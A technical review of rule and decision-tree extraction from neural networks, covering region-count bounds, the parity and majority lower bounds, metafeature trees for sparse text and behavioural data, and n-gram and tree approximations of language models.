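A first layer with 64 units has 2⁶⁴ on/off patterns, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and Aytekin calls a tree that size intractable. But many of the patterns may be impossible. Each first-layer unit divides the input space in two along a flat boundary, which is a line when there are two inputs and a plane when there are three. With two inputs, one line makes two regions and a second makes at most four. A third line can cross each of the others only once, so the crossings cut it into at most three pieces, each of which divides one existing region.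 Three units therefore make at most seven regions, although they have eight on/off patterns.

In general, m units on d inputs create at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

regions, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i units from m. The count is exact when the boundaries are in general position, as randomly chosen ones are. If d is at least m, the sum is 2ᵐ and every pattern occurs.

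| Inputs | Regions with 20 units | Regions with 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 211 | 5,051 |
| 10 | 616,666 | 1.9 × 10¹³ |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 7.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 784 | 1,048,576 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

With two inputs, Aytekin's 64 units would make at most 2,081 regions. The number of regions therefore explodes when a network has both many units and many inputs, as an image network does.

Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, use this for networks with few inputs. Their algorithm adds a branch only after checking that some input could reach it. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, the size of the tree is then at most polynomial in the width of the network, but the number of inputs appears in the exponent. With d inputs, doubling the width multiplies the bound by 2ᵈ for each hidden layer, so by 4 with two inputs and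 by 16 with four.

They tried the algorithm on two standard control tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, with two inputs, and balancing a pole on a cart, with four. The trees for the pole grew faster, which they attribute to the extra inputs, but every conversion took less than a minute. The trees were useful for a program that checks whether a controller will always reach its goal, because it can use a tree's tests even if they mean nothing to a person. Checking the tree instead of the network was up to 21 times faster for the car and up to twice as fast for the pole.

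Monke and colleagues save more by building only the branches that training examples reach. They compared their method, RENTT, with an earlier exact algorithm on three small tabular datasets. Extrapolating to 10,000 hidden units, they estimate that RENTT would take 3 to 30 minutes and the earlier algorithm around 6 × 10⁴⁹ years. RENTT would still need 31 to 630 GB of memory, and they expect difficulties with images.

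This smaller tree covers only the patterns in the training data, so a new input with a different pattern needs a new branch. The tree has at most one leaf per training example, but in a large network nearly every example may have its own pattern. The tree would then be close to a list of the training examples, with a linear function for each.

### How many regions do typical networks have?

The maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth, because boundaries from later layers bend wherever they meet boundaries from earlier layers and so can cross many more times than in a shallow network. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) argues that networks in practice come nowhere near this maximum. A boundary can bend back and forth many times only if a unit's sum repeatedly rises and falls through its threshold. This requires either very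 steep slopes or careful coordination between units, and neither is likely with random starting weights or easy to learn.

They proved that, under mild conditions on the weights, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most

(T × number of units)ᵈ / d!

when there are at least as many units as inputs. T is a constant that depends on how steep the network's functions are and how its thresholds are spread. Depth does not appear in the formula except through the number of units.

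Hanin and Rolnick's experiments agree with the formula. They trained networks with three layers of 32 units to memorise random labels for points in a plane, a task that having many regions makes easier. With T = 1, the formula predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. The networks started with about that many, and training never increased the number by more than a small constant factor. For networks trained on MNIST digits, they counted regions on planes through the space of images and again found about half the square of the number of units.

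Their result rules out depth as a reason for the explosion, but not the number of inputs. When a network has no more units than inputs, their bound is 2 to the power of the number of units, which is the number of possible patterns. For a network with 96 hidden units and 784 pixels, the bound is 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸. The few thousand regions on a slice do not contradict this, because a slice has only two dimensions. With 10,000 units and 784 inputs, the other formula applies and gives about 10¹²⁰⁰ if T is 1. This is far below the 10³⁰¹⁰ possible patterns, but a tree that size would still be too large to read.

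A network with many regions may still have a small faithful tree, because many neighbouring regions may lead to the same decision, as four of the six leaves in the loan example do. If a network's output weights are all zero, its hidden units still divide up the input space, but a tree with one leaf reproduces its output exactly. To show that no small tree exists, we need an argument about the function the network computes and the tests the tree can use.

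### Functions that force a tree to be large

Two simple functions of n yes/no inputs provide such an argument. One is parity, which is whether an odd number of inputs are on. A tree that tests one input at a time needs 2ⁿ leaves to compute parity, because every path must test all n inputs. If a path skipped one, flipping that input would change the parity but lead to the same leaf.

A small network can compute parity. If s is the number of inputs that are on, the function

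ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − …

zigzags between 0 and 1 and equals 1 exactly when s is odd. It needs n hidden units, each of which adds up the inputs and subtracts a constant. With 30 inputs, 30 units do the work of about a billion leaves.

Trained networks rarely have to compute parity, so the majority function is probably a more relevant case. It outputs 1 when more than half of its n inputs are on, and a single unit computes it by adding the inputs and comparing the total with n/2. Many real decisions have roughly this form, with many inputs each contributing a little evidence.

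When n is odd, the path to any leaf that answers yes must include tests of at least (n + 1)/2 inputs that are on. Otherwise the untested inputs could all be off, and the answer should be no. For a combination with exactly (n + 1)/2 inputs on, the path must therefore test every one of them, so two different combinations of this kind cannot share a leaf. The tree thus has at least C(n, (n + 1)/2) leaves that answer yes and, by symmetry, at least that many that answer no.

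With three voters, this means at least three leaves for yes and three for no. A tree that checks the votes one at a time and stops once one side has a majority has exactly six leaves, and the same strategy gives the minimum for any odd n. The argument also applies to a list of overlapping rules, because each rule for "yes" must require at least (n + 1)/2 inputs to be on.

Both functions need only small trees if each split can test whether at least k inputs are on, for any k. Majority then takes one split, with k = (n + 1)/2. Parity needs n + 1 leaves, one for each possible number of inputs that are on, because neighbouring counts have opposite parities and can't share a leaf.

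| Inputs | Majority: minimum "yes" leaves, one input per test | Parity: leaves, one input per test | Majority: total leaves, count tests | Parity: leaves, count tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 462 | 2,048 | 2 | 12 |
| 21 | 352,716 | 2,097,152 | 2 | 22 |
| 101 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 2 | 102 |

For 101 inputs, the parity tree needs at most seven tests on any path, because each test can halve the range of possible counts. Trepan's m-of-n tests also compare a count with a threshold. The exact tree of the zigzag network is also small, because the network's boundaries are all parallel and create only n + 1 regions. Its tests use weighted sums of every input, but a person can read them because the weights are all equal, which makes each sum a count.

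The size of a tree therefore depends on the tests it may use, so meaningless split variables and exponential growth are not independent explanations for why extraction fails. A tree can be huge because it can test only single inputs and has to rebuild a useful quantity, such as a count, on every branch. Letting the tree test that quantity directly removes this growth.

But new variables cannot help with every function. Suppose we choose a million tests of any kind in advance for functions of 20 yes/no inputs. There are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 such functions, and far fewer trees with up to 45,000 leaves over those tests, so nearly all the functions need a larger tree. Better split variables only help if they match the structure of what the network computes. A tree can also be made small by putting all the difficulty into the variable. For example, a tree that splits on "the network approves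 this applicant" has two leaves and perfect fidelity, but it doesn't explain how the network decides.

### Trees that only have to be roughly right

These lower bounds assume that the tree matches the network on every input. In practice, a tree with 95% fidelity would be a success, so it matters how much smaller an approximate tree can be.

For parity on uniformly random inputs, an approximate tree is not much smaller than the exact one. A leaf whose path skips even one input bit is correct exactly half the time. To reach 90% fidelity, leaves that test every bit must cover 80% of the possible inputs, which takes about 860 million leaves for 30 bits.

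To compute majority, a tree can test only some of the inputs and output the majority among those. The table shows the results for a majority function of 101 inputs, each on or off with equal probability.

| Inputs polled | Leaves | Approximate fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 54% |
| 9 | 252 | 60% |
| 21 | 705,432 | 65% |
| 51 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 75% |
| 101 | 4 × 10²⁹ | 100% |

A tree could stop early when one side is well ahead, but its size would still grow exponentially with the number of inputs, n. To keep the error rate at any fixed level below one half, the tree has to test a fixed share c of the inputs for a substantial share of input combinations. A leaf at depth k covers only one in 2ᵏ of all combinations, so the number of leaves grows at least in proportion to 2ᶜⁿ.

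Overlapping rules can approximate majority much more compactly than trees can. O'Donnell and Wimmer proved in 2007 that the smallest set of rules that approximates majority to within a fixed error grows exponentially in √n rather than in n (reported in Amano, *Bounds on the Size of Small Depth Circuits for Approximating Majority*, 2009). *Approximating Boolean Functions with Disjunctive Normal Form* (2020) gives an upper bound of the form 2^(c√n/ε), where c is a constant and ε is the permitted error rate, so halving the error squares the bound.

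A simple construction shows why overlap helps. It uses about 0.69 × 2ʷ rules, each of which outputs yes if w randomly chosen inputs are all on. When slightly more than half the inputs are on, at least one rule is more likely to output yes. With 101 inputs and w = 10, the resulting 710 rules agree with the majority on about 73% of random settings of the inputs, on average. The polling tree needed around 5 × 10¹⁴ leaves for a similar result. Still, a person reading 710 random combinations of ten inputs would have trouble discovering that together they represent "more than half".

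Rules that build on the conclusions of other rules are even more compact. Amano proved that with d alternating layers of "and" and "or", the size needed for n inputs grows exponentially in n^(1/(2d − 2)). For 10,000 inputs, going from two layers to three reduces n^(1/(2d − 2)) from 100 to 10. This gives some mathematical support for keeping intermediate conclusions, which DeepRED removes by substitution.

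All these results are for uniformly random inputs, where most votes are close. Realistic data can be much easier. Suppose the inputs come in two equally common kinds, and each switch is independently on with probability 80% in one kind and 20% in the other. A tree that takes the majority of five switches has 20 leaves and identifies the kind 94% of the time. Using nine switches takes 252 leaves and raises this to 98%. When the network has 101 switches, the kind almost always determines the overall majority, so the trees match the network's output at about the same rates. These rates would barely change with a million switches.

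This may be why 48 short rules could reproduce a network with 1,000 gene measurements as inputs, if many of those measurements carried the same information. Craven's promoter networks look more like the close vote, because they gave significant weight to many inputs and larger trees did not reproduce them well. The exponential bounds therefore do not rule out small, faithful trees for real networks, but they predict difficulty when the decision depends on many weak pieces of evidence that do not overlap. A tree that is accurate on average will then make most of its mistakes on the close cases.

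### Transformers

The exact equivalence does not carry over to transformers as it stands, because softmax attention is not piecewise linear. Suppose a model attends to two positions with scores 0 and s. The weight on the second is eˢ/(1 + eˢ), which is 0.50, 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 for s = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The curve has no straight section, so no finite set of on/off tests reduces it to linear functions. Attention also computes the scores by multiplying vectors that both depend on the input, and multiplies further vectors by the resulting weights. Villani and McBurney show that even in a ReLU network, multiplying the outputs of two layers leads to "higher order forms, instead of linear models".

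Many language models also use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. Aytekin includes these by treating a smooth curve as infinitely many straight pieces. A single unit then gives a node infinitely many branches, which Aytekin concedes "might not be a useful result". Replacing the curve with a few straight pieces makes the tree finite but no longer exact.

A language model has a trivial exact tree, because its input is a finite list of tokens. The tree could test each token in turn and store the model's output for every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would need about 10⁴⁷ leaves for texts of ten tokens alone.

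The equivalence does apply to a single feedforward layer inside a transformer if its units are ReLUs. In small language models, such a layer often has 768 inputs and 3,072 units, for which the one-layer formula gives a maximum of more than 10⁷⁰⁰ regions. The tree's inputs would be the 768 numbers in the vector at one position, each of which usually has no more meaning on its own than a pixel.

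## Text as word counts: rules over thousands of sparse inputs

Words seem to be better split variables than pixels, since a reader knows what each word means. Before language models, many text classifiers represented a document as a bag of words, which is a table row with one column per vocabulary word, holding that word's count or a weighted version of it. This table omits word order, which methods that predict the next word have to use. Records of behaviour have the same form, with a column for each page a person might like or each product they might buy. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021) tested whether small trees could reproduce classifiers trained on both kinds of table in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*.

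### Sparsity and coverage

These tables are sparse, meaning nearly every cell is zero. Ramon and colleagues take an example from *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), which predicted personal traits such as intelligence from the Facebook pages people had liked. Users liked an average of 170 of the 55,814 pages, so the average page was liked by only 0.3% of users, or about 180 of the study's 58,000 volunteers. Liking "Curly Fries" was one of the best predictors of high intelligence, but it can explain the prediction only for the few people who liked that page.

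The coverage of an input is the number of cases in which it isn't zero, and the coverage of a rule is the number of cases it classifies. A rule that requires a like for one average page covers about 180 people. If likes were independent, a rule that required two such pages would cover less than one person. A rule can also require that someone has not liked a page, but nearly everybody meets that condition. After five tests on average pages, 98.5% of users would have liked none of them and would still be in the same leaf. Popular pages have higher coverage, but they may be less informative about the person.

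Low coverage can also keep a tree learner from choosing a reliable test. CART, the learner that Ramon and colleagues use, picks the split that most reduces Gini impurity, which for two classes is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of one class. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" for 30% of users, so the impurity is 0.42. Testing for a page that 0.3% of users like, all of them in the "yes" group, reduces the impurity by only 0.003. A test that divides users into two halves, with 45% and 15% "yes", is much less reliable but reduces the impurity by 0.045.

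Moeyersoms, d'Alessandro and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Classification Models Built on High-Dimensional Sparse Data*, studied a classifier that predicted interest in a luxury retailer from several million yes/no inputs, each recording whether someone had visited a particular web address. They kept only the top-ranked inputs, set the rest to zero, and counted how many users still got a positive prediction. Ranking the inputs by their weight in the model explained only about half as many users as rankings that also reflected coverage, or how often each input occurred. One of those rankings put eBay first, although it was only 17th by weight.

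Discarding most of the inputs would make extraction easier, but it usually makes the classifier worse. Ramon and colleagues cite a benchmark of 41 behavioural datasets in which many inputs contributed to the predictions. In this respect the classifiers resemble the majority function, which is hard to represent with a tree that tests one input at a time.

### Three obstacles to extraction

Ramon and colleagues observe that researchers had mostly validated rule extraction on benchmark tables with up to about 50 variables. They identify three obstacles to using it on text and behavioural data. A faithful surrogate may need hundreds or even thousands of rules. Learning those rules may take too much computation, and some algorithms can't handle the number of inputs in such data. A single word or "like" may also mean little to a reader out of context, even in a short rule.

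In *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018) extracted rules from a neural network that used word counts. The network had two hidden layers and sorted newsgroup posts into space, medicine, electronics and cryptography. To keep rule learning manageable, they used only 1,000 of its 30,346 inputs. Averaged over the four classes, the rules had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.69. When the rules assigned a post to a class, the network nearly always agreed, but the rules missed about three in ten of the posts that the network put there.

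Ramon and colleagues cite this work as a case where extraction needed hundreds of rules, but the published lists for space, medicine and electronics have only 13 to 19 rules each. Most of the space rules test a single word, such as "orbit" or "nasa". The electronics rules are harder to interpret. One requires the word "used" to be present and eight others, including "people", "key" and "medication", to be absent, so a reader learns very little about electronics from it. It was right for 36 of the 43 posts it covered, apparently because it ruled out the other classes.

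The scores are also probably too favourable. Before learning the rules, Sushil and colleagues multiplied each input by its effect on the class the network had predicted, and kept only the sign of the result. A value of 1 for "orbit" means that the word is present and raises the score of the predicted class. The inputs to the rules therefore already contain some information about the prediction the rules are supposed to reproduce, and nobody can apply the rules to a new post without running the network first.

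### Grouping inputs into metafeatures

Ramon and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and give the tree different variables. A metafeature is a group of related inputs that the tree can test as one quantity, such as the share of a person's likes that went to pages about cooking. They ask for four properties:

- There should be far fewer metafeatures than original inputs.
- Each should be nonzero in more cases than a single input is.
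- Together they should preserve the information needed to predict the classifier's output.
- A person should be able to understand what each one means.

Experts can define the groups by hand, but Ramon and colleagues mostly derive them from the data. Their main method is non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the n × m table X of people and pages as a product LR, where L is n × k and R is k × m. Each row of R is a pattern of pages that tend to attract the same people, and its entries show how strongly each page belongs to the pattern. Ramon and colleagues assign each page to the pattern in which it has the largest entry. They then calculate the share of a person's likes that fall in each group. Someone with 50 likes, six of them in a group about interior design, gets a value of 12% for that metafeature.

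Grouping inputs greatly increases coverage. In a Facebook dataset from Flanders that Ramon and colleagues use, the average person liked about 97 of 5,357 pages, or 0.018 likes per page. When the pages are combined into 70 groups, the average rises to 1.4 likes per group.

### Results on nine datasets

Seven of the datasets record behaviour and two contain text. Ramon and colleagues limited the trees to a depth of five, which allows at most 32 rules with up to five conditions each. They used separate validation data to choose the depth and the number of metafeatures, between 10 and 1,000.

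The main classifiers are logistic regressions, which add a fixed weight for each active input and compare the total with a threshold. A word therefore pushes the total in the same direction in every document. If small trees can't reproduce such a classifier, it can't be because a word's effect depends on its context.

All results in the table are percentages, and each arrow goes from the result for trees over single inputs to the result for trees over metafeatures. The "one leaf" column gives the approximate baseline from always choosing the more common answer. This baseline can be calculated from the class shares because Ramon and colleagues set each classifier's threshold to match those shares.

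| Data and prediction | Inputs | Metafeatures | One leaf | Fidelity | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, small: gender | 1,682 | 100 | 71.1 | 72.4 → 75.3 | 5.9 → 5.5 | 68.9 → 72.0 |
| MovieLens, large: gender | 3,883 | 10 | 71.7 | 75.5 → 78.9 | 8.5 → 75.2 | 73.3 → 74.2 |
| Airline tweets: sentiment | 5,183 | 700 | 83.9 | 90.5 → 90.8 | 33.1 → 17.7 | 87.4 → 88.0 |
| Facebook likes: gender | 5,357 | 70 | 67.6 | 75.1 → 81.7 | 11.7 → 18.8 | 74.8 → 79.7 |
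| Yahoo Movies: gender | 11,915 | 100 | 71.1 | 77.3 → 80.4 | 22.6 → 18.9 | 72.9 → 74.1 |
| Supermarket purchases: age | 23,719 | 10 | 54.8 | 68.7 → 69.4 | 20.4 → 76.6 | 57.4 → 58.7 |
| News posts: atheism or not | 41,356 | 70 | 95.8 | 96.4 → 96.1 | 26.5 → 15.8 | 96.1 → 95.8 |
| Profile ratings: gender | 166,353 | 10 | 55.5 | 77.2 → 94.5 | 24.3 → 65.4 | 94.4 → 87.9 |
| Flickr pictures: popularity | 190,991 | 30 | 63.1 | 63.2 → 83.7 | 38.4 → 38.7 | 63.2 → 79.7 |

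Metafeatures raised fidelity on eight of the nine datasets, by an average of 6 percentage points over all nine. The coverage problem is clearest on Flickr, where the tree over single inputs did no better than a tree with a single leaf and found almost none of the pictures that the classifier labeled popular. With 30 metafeatures, fidelity on Flickr rose by 20 points.

But most of the average gain comes from Flickr and the profile ratings, and the other seven datasets gained only 2.4 points on average. Metafeatures made almost no difference on text, adding 0.3 points for the tweets and losing 0.3 for the news posts. Only about 4% of the news posts concern atheism, so a tree can have high fidelity even if it reproduces the atheism labels poorly. A better measure there is the F-score, which combines precision and recall on the posts that the classifier labels as atheism. It was 33% with single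 words and 28% with metafeatures, so neither tree reproduced those labels well.

The profile ratings, from a Czech social network, are unusual because the tree over single inputs was more accurate (94.4%) than the classifier (82.7%). These figures and the tree's fidelity imply that the tree was right in about three quarters of the cases where the two disagreed. Using metafeatures produced a tree that matched the less accurate classifier more closely. Ramon and colleagues conclude that this problem doesn't call for extraction, since a small tree trained on the data would be the better model. Accuracy improved on seven of the other eight datasets.

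Stability measures whether slightly different training data lead to a tree with the same variables. Ramon and colleagues drew ten random resamples of the training data and built a tree from each. For every pair of trees, they divided the number of shared variables by the number that appeared in either tree. Two metafeatures counted as the same if they shared at least 14 of their 20 most important inputs.

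Metafeatures were more stable on five datasets and less stable on four. The three large gains all came with only ten metafeatures, and are partly due to trees having so few variables to choose from. If two trees each use eight of the ten, they must share at least six, which gives a stability of at least 60%. Adding metafeatures often improved fidelity up to a point, but generally reduced stability.

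Handmade categories were available for two datasets. On Facebook, 50 categories gave a fidelity of 77.7%, between the results for single pages and for groups derived from the data. On the larger MovieLens dataset, 18 categories gave 71.5%, no better than a tree with one leaf. Evidently, categories that make sense to people do not always separate the cases that a classifier separates.

### What the groups mean

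Ramon and colleagues assumed that the groups derived from the data were meaningful, and did not test whether people understand the trees. They named each group by looking at the inputs with the largest weights. The journal version, *Can Metafeatures Help Improve Explanations of Prediction Models* (2024), prints some of these groups, and the names often fit loosely. The top 20 pages in "Female media" include fashion brands and women's magazines, but also Belgium's national football team. A rule that requires at least 3% of a person's films to be dramas is also less clear than it sounds, because the group called "Drama" includes *Muppet Treasure Island*, *A Goofy Movie* and *Dracula: Dead and Loving It*.

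The groups can still help reveal what a classifier has learned. In the news data, one metafeature collected words such as "Manhattan", "Bronx" and "Beauchaine". They came from the signature of Bob Beauchaine, who wrote about 7% of the posts on atheism. The tree used this group to predict atheism, which showed that the classifier had partly learned to recognise an author instead of a subject. The tree over single words had slightly higher fidelity but did not make this problem easy to see.

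A more basic limitation is that the factorisation uses only the data, not the classifier. A logistic regression has a separate weight for every page, and two pages in the "Interior design" group could push its prediction in opposite directions. The tree can match the output because the group as a whole correlates with it, even though the classifier computes no value for the group. By contrast, according to *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel first reduced about 55,000 likes to 100 components and then predicted from those. A tree over the components would at least split on variables that the model used.

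### Reading variables from inside a text classifier

*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes the variables from the classifier itself. It studies small language models fine-tuned for tasks such as detecting spam or toxic comments. At several layers, it translates the model's activations into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary and keeps the highest-scoring words. Each variable records whether a given word is among those kept. The variable for "worse" can therefore be on for a negative review that doesn't contain that word. The method selects the variables whose frequency differs most between the classifier's two outputs, then fits a weighted sum of them to reproduce the classifier's decisions.

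On five tasks, a weighted sum of 32 literal words matched 74.6% of the classifier's decisions on average. A single internal variable matched 80.4%, and 16 matched 91.6%. Both used the same data and fitting method, so the difference comes from the variables. This difference is much larger than the effect of metafeatures on Ramon and colleagues' two text datasets, although the classifiers and tasks are different.

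The word attached to each of these variables is only a label for a pattern of activity, and the absence of "bad" from the readings does not mean "not bad". A variable that matches 80% of decisions by itself may also be nearly the same as the verdict, in which case the rule leaves most of the classifier's work unexplained. Gao and colleagues excluded the names of the tasks and classes from the variables, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. They also ran the rules without the original classifier, with about 91% fidelity on six tasks, but they had to train a separate neural network with 33 million parameters to compute the variables from the text.

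## Predicting the next word with n-gram rules and decision trees

The text classifiers above chose between a few classes, and most of the rules extracted from them ignored word order. A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary for texts of any length, and the order of the words matters. Researchers have tried to approximate these predictions with n-gram rules, decision trees and finite automata.

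### Why the next token is a harder target

OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A decision tree that reproduced its output would need up to 50,257 probabilities at each leaf instead of one label. Most of these probabilities would be negligible, as *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) points out.

The number of possible inputs is a bigger problem. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ possible three-token contexts, and a training text of 480 million tokens can contain at most one in 260,000 of them. The number of contexts grows exponentially with their length, so learning each one separately makes poor use of data, as *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) notes.

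Most possible contexts are nonsense, and the last few words often make the next one easy to guess. But sometimes the next word depends on a distant one. "The soup was hot, so she put it back on the" probably continues with "table", while "The soup was not hot, so she put it back on the" probably continues with "stove", even though the last eight words are the same. In "The lorry got stuck under the bridge because it was too", the next word could be "tall" if "it" is the lorry or "low" if "it" is the bridge, and changing "under" to "on" makes "heavy" more likely than either. If a story introduces Aunt Marta and "Aunt" appears again 300 words later, the next word is probably "Marta".

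The simple rule for the last case is to find the previous occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. Transformers can do this with an induction head, a circuit of two attention layers. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that the same circuit can also use inexact matches, which is useful because long exact matches are rare. A tree that tests which token is at which position can't represent "copy what followed". It needs a separate branch for every combination of name and position, so 1,000 names and 500 positions require half a million branches. Each test is easy to understand, so the problem here is the number of branches needed to cover the context, not meaningless variables.

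### N-gram rules chosen after the fact

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens, and an n-gram model predicts the next token from how often each token followed the same few tokens in the training text. If "the dog" occurs 200 times and "barked" follows it 30 times, the model gives "barked" a probability of 15%.

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, asked how well such rules describe a transformer's predictions. Each rule looks at up to seven of the most recent tokens, and can keep a token, drop it or replace it with a wildcard. For the context "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed exactly those words, another drops "tired" and counts what followed "the dog", and a third counts what followed "the", any one word, and "dog". With seven tokens there are several hundred such rules. (Related rules, which can also test for absent tokens or count them, describe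 some attention features in GPT-2 small.)

For every position in a text, Nguyen compared the transformer's probabilities with those of each rule and selected the rule with the smallest distance,

½ × (sum over all tokens of the absolute difference in probability).

Nguyen then checked whether the selected rule and the transformer gave the highest probability to the same token. The main experiments used a 160-million-parameter transformer trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated by GPT-4. Nguyen also tested a 1.4-billion-parameter transformer trained on Wikipedia. The table gives the share of positions at which the top tokens matched, with up to seven tokens of context.

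| Rule used at each position | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Longest recent sequence that occurs in the training text | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Closest rule that keeps all of the last few tokens | 65.6% | 52.8% |
| Closest rule that keeps or drops each token | 71.1% | 58.3% |
| Closest rule that keeps, drops or replaces each token | 78.0% | 65.0% |

Selecting rules by the largest single difference in probability instead gives the paper's headline figures of 79% and 68%.

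Only the top row describes a procedure that someone could follow without the transformer. In the other rows, Nguyen selected the rule after seeing the prediction it was supposed to match. The first two rows use the same set of rules, so the nine-point difference between them comes entirely from choosing in hindsight.

When there are many rules, choosing one after seeing the transformer's prediction can greatly raise the match rate. Suppose ten rules each match the transformer's top token 20% of the time, independently. At least one will match 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, of the time, but a rule picked in advance will match only 20% of the time. A set with one rule for every token in the vocabulary would always contain a match.

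Nguyen recognised this danger and showed that the selected rules also get closer to the transformer's full set of probabilities. The average distance on TinyStories is 0.27 for the largest set of rules, compared with 0.47 for the fixed rule. The match is therefore not trivial, although a distance of 0.27 means 27% of the probability is on the wrong tokens.

Nguyen calls the results descriptive rather than explanatory, because an explanation would have to predict when and why each rule applies. An extracted model would need further rules to choose the right n-gram rule from the context alone, and much of the transformer's predictive ability may lie in that choice. The n-gram rules also depend on tables of counts, and the table for each n-gram length can have as many rows as the training text has tokens. A rule such as "count what followed 'the dog'" is easy to understand, but the tables behind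 such rules have hundreds of millions of entries, too many for a person to read.

Some predictions seem to follow rules more closely than others. Nguyen trained five transformers on the same stories in different orders and found that when all five agreed on a prediction, some n-gram rule was usually close to it, even if the context was rare. The size of the network affected the match between rules and predictions much less than the difficulty of the text did. For models that went through the training text once, the match on Wikipedia rose from 63.8% at 160 million parameters to 65.0% at 1.4 billion.

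The study does not cover what a model learns from the text in front of it, such as Aunt Marta's name. Nguyen thinks the best language models clearly go well beyond n-gram rules, for example when they write a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics. Nguyen suggests that rules over categories of words might work where rules over individual tokens do not, but leaves finding them to future work.

### One formula for all words

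Later work has avoided the problem of hindsight by using a single formula for every prediction. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, studied 1,418 snapshots of language models, taken at different stages of training and ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. For each snapshot they fitted

log probability of a word = a + b × log frequency + c × log 5-gram probability + d × similarity to context.

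The frequency is how common the word is overall, the 5-gram probability depends on the four words before it, and the similarity measures how close its meaning is to that of the preceding words. The weights a to d are the same for every word.

At its best, the formula explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in a model's log probabilities. This peak came early in training, when the models still predicted poorly and relied heavily on word frequency. The fit then fell, and it fell most for the largest models, as they began to outperform smaller models on standard benchmarks. After the earliest steps, it never went below 50%. The test used words within single sentences, so it gives little evidence about dependencies over longer distances.

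Transformers seem to contain some parts that work like n-gram models. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) searched them for small parts that predict the next token from the current one alone. Michaelov and colleagues cite its finding that such parts persist throughout training but seem to become less effective and less distinct. The n-gram rules may therefore describe one component of the computation, with others added later in training.

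Researchers have also tried trees of tokens. *GPT as a Monte Carlo Language Tree* (2025) represents a GPT model as a tree with a token at each node and a probability on each branch. The tree matches the model by construction, but it is only a table of the model's outputs, like the trivial exact tree described earlier. *What's in a Tree?* (2026) proposes approximating language with hierarchical n-gram models called tree-grams.

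### Decision trees that write stories

Decision trees can also learn to predict text directly. In *On the Power of Decision Trees in Auto-Regressive Language Modeling*, Gan, Galanti and colleagues (2024) trained trees on TinyStories without using a transformer's predictions. Their results therefore measure how well trees can model language, not how faithfully they can copy a network.

They had to turn a text of any length into a fixed number of variables. They used Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a vector of 100 numbers, so that words used in similar ways have similar vectors. They then averaged the vectors of all the words so far, giving recent words more weight:

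v = αΨ(last word) + α²Ψ(word before it) + α³Ψ(word before that) + …

Here Ψ is a word's vector and α is a number between 0 and 1. Each node of a tree compares one of the 100 coordinates of v with a threshold. The trees together predict a vector for the next word, and the program outputs the word whose vector is closest. It adds that word to the text, updates v and repeats. Because the trees predict 100 numbers, they don't need a separate output for each word in the vocabulary.

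The average retains word order only through the weights, which shrink quickly with distance from the last word. If α were 0.8, a word twenty places before the last one would have about 1% of the last word's weight, and Aunt Marta's name would have almost none after 300 words. The word "not" also adds the same vector to the sum whatever it negates.

Gan and colleagues gave the models 100 short story openings, had them write the next 20 words, and asked GPT-4 to grade the results out of ten.

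| Text | Size | Grammar | Creativity | Consistency | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 1 million parameters | 4.42 | 2.70 | 6.32 | 3.65 |
| Tree ensemble | 0.3 million nodes | 7.85 | 4.10 | 7.36 | 5.39 |
| Larger transformer | 33 million parameters | 7.80 | 6.87 | 9.10 | 7.65 |
| Original stories | – | 8.21 | 6.32 | 7.87 | 7.56 |

The trees clearly beat the small transformer and match the larger one on grammar, but they are far behind the larger one on creativity and plot. The sizes are hard to compare because the figure for the trees leaves out the word vectors, which contain over 1.6 million numbers. More importantly, a fading average should do best in a test like this, because a 20-word continuation of a very short opening rarely depends on anything far back in the text.

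The ensemble isn't readable in any useful sense. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that a single Word2Vec coordinate may not mean anything. To produce readable splits, they sorted the word vectors into 20 clusters, picked a representative word for each, and rewrote every vector as a combination of those 20 words. A node can then roughly test whether the text contains words similar to "Lily", a common name in the stories. But most words affect several of the 20 coordinates, positively or negatively, so the test can pass without "Lily" or any similar name in the text.

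The paper shows 31 nodes of the first tree, about 0.01% of the nodes in the ensemble that it compares with transformers. Reading one tree would not be enough to understand a prediction, because each prediction is the sum of the outputs of all the trees.

Better variables did help on another task. On four kinds of reasoning question, trees were right 63.2% of the time on average when they used GPT-2's word vectors and 77.4% when they used its output vectors, which already take context into account. Each test had only 50 questions, so the individual results are noisy, but the average gain is large. It fits the results on images, where the network also did the difficult part first, and trees over its learned features did much better than trees over pixels.

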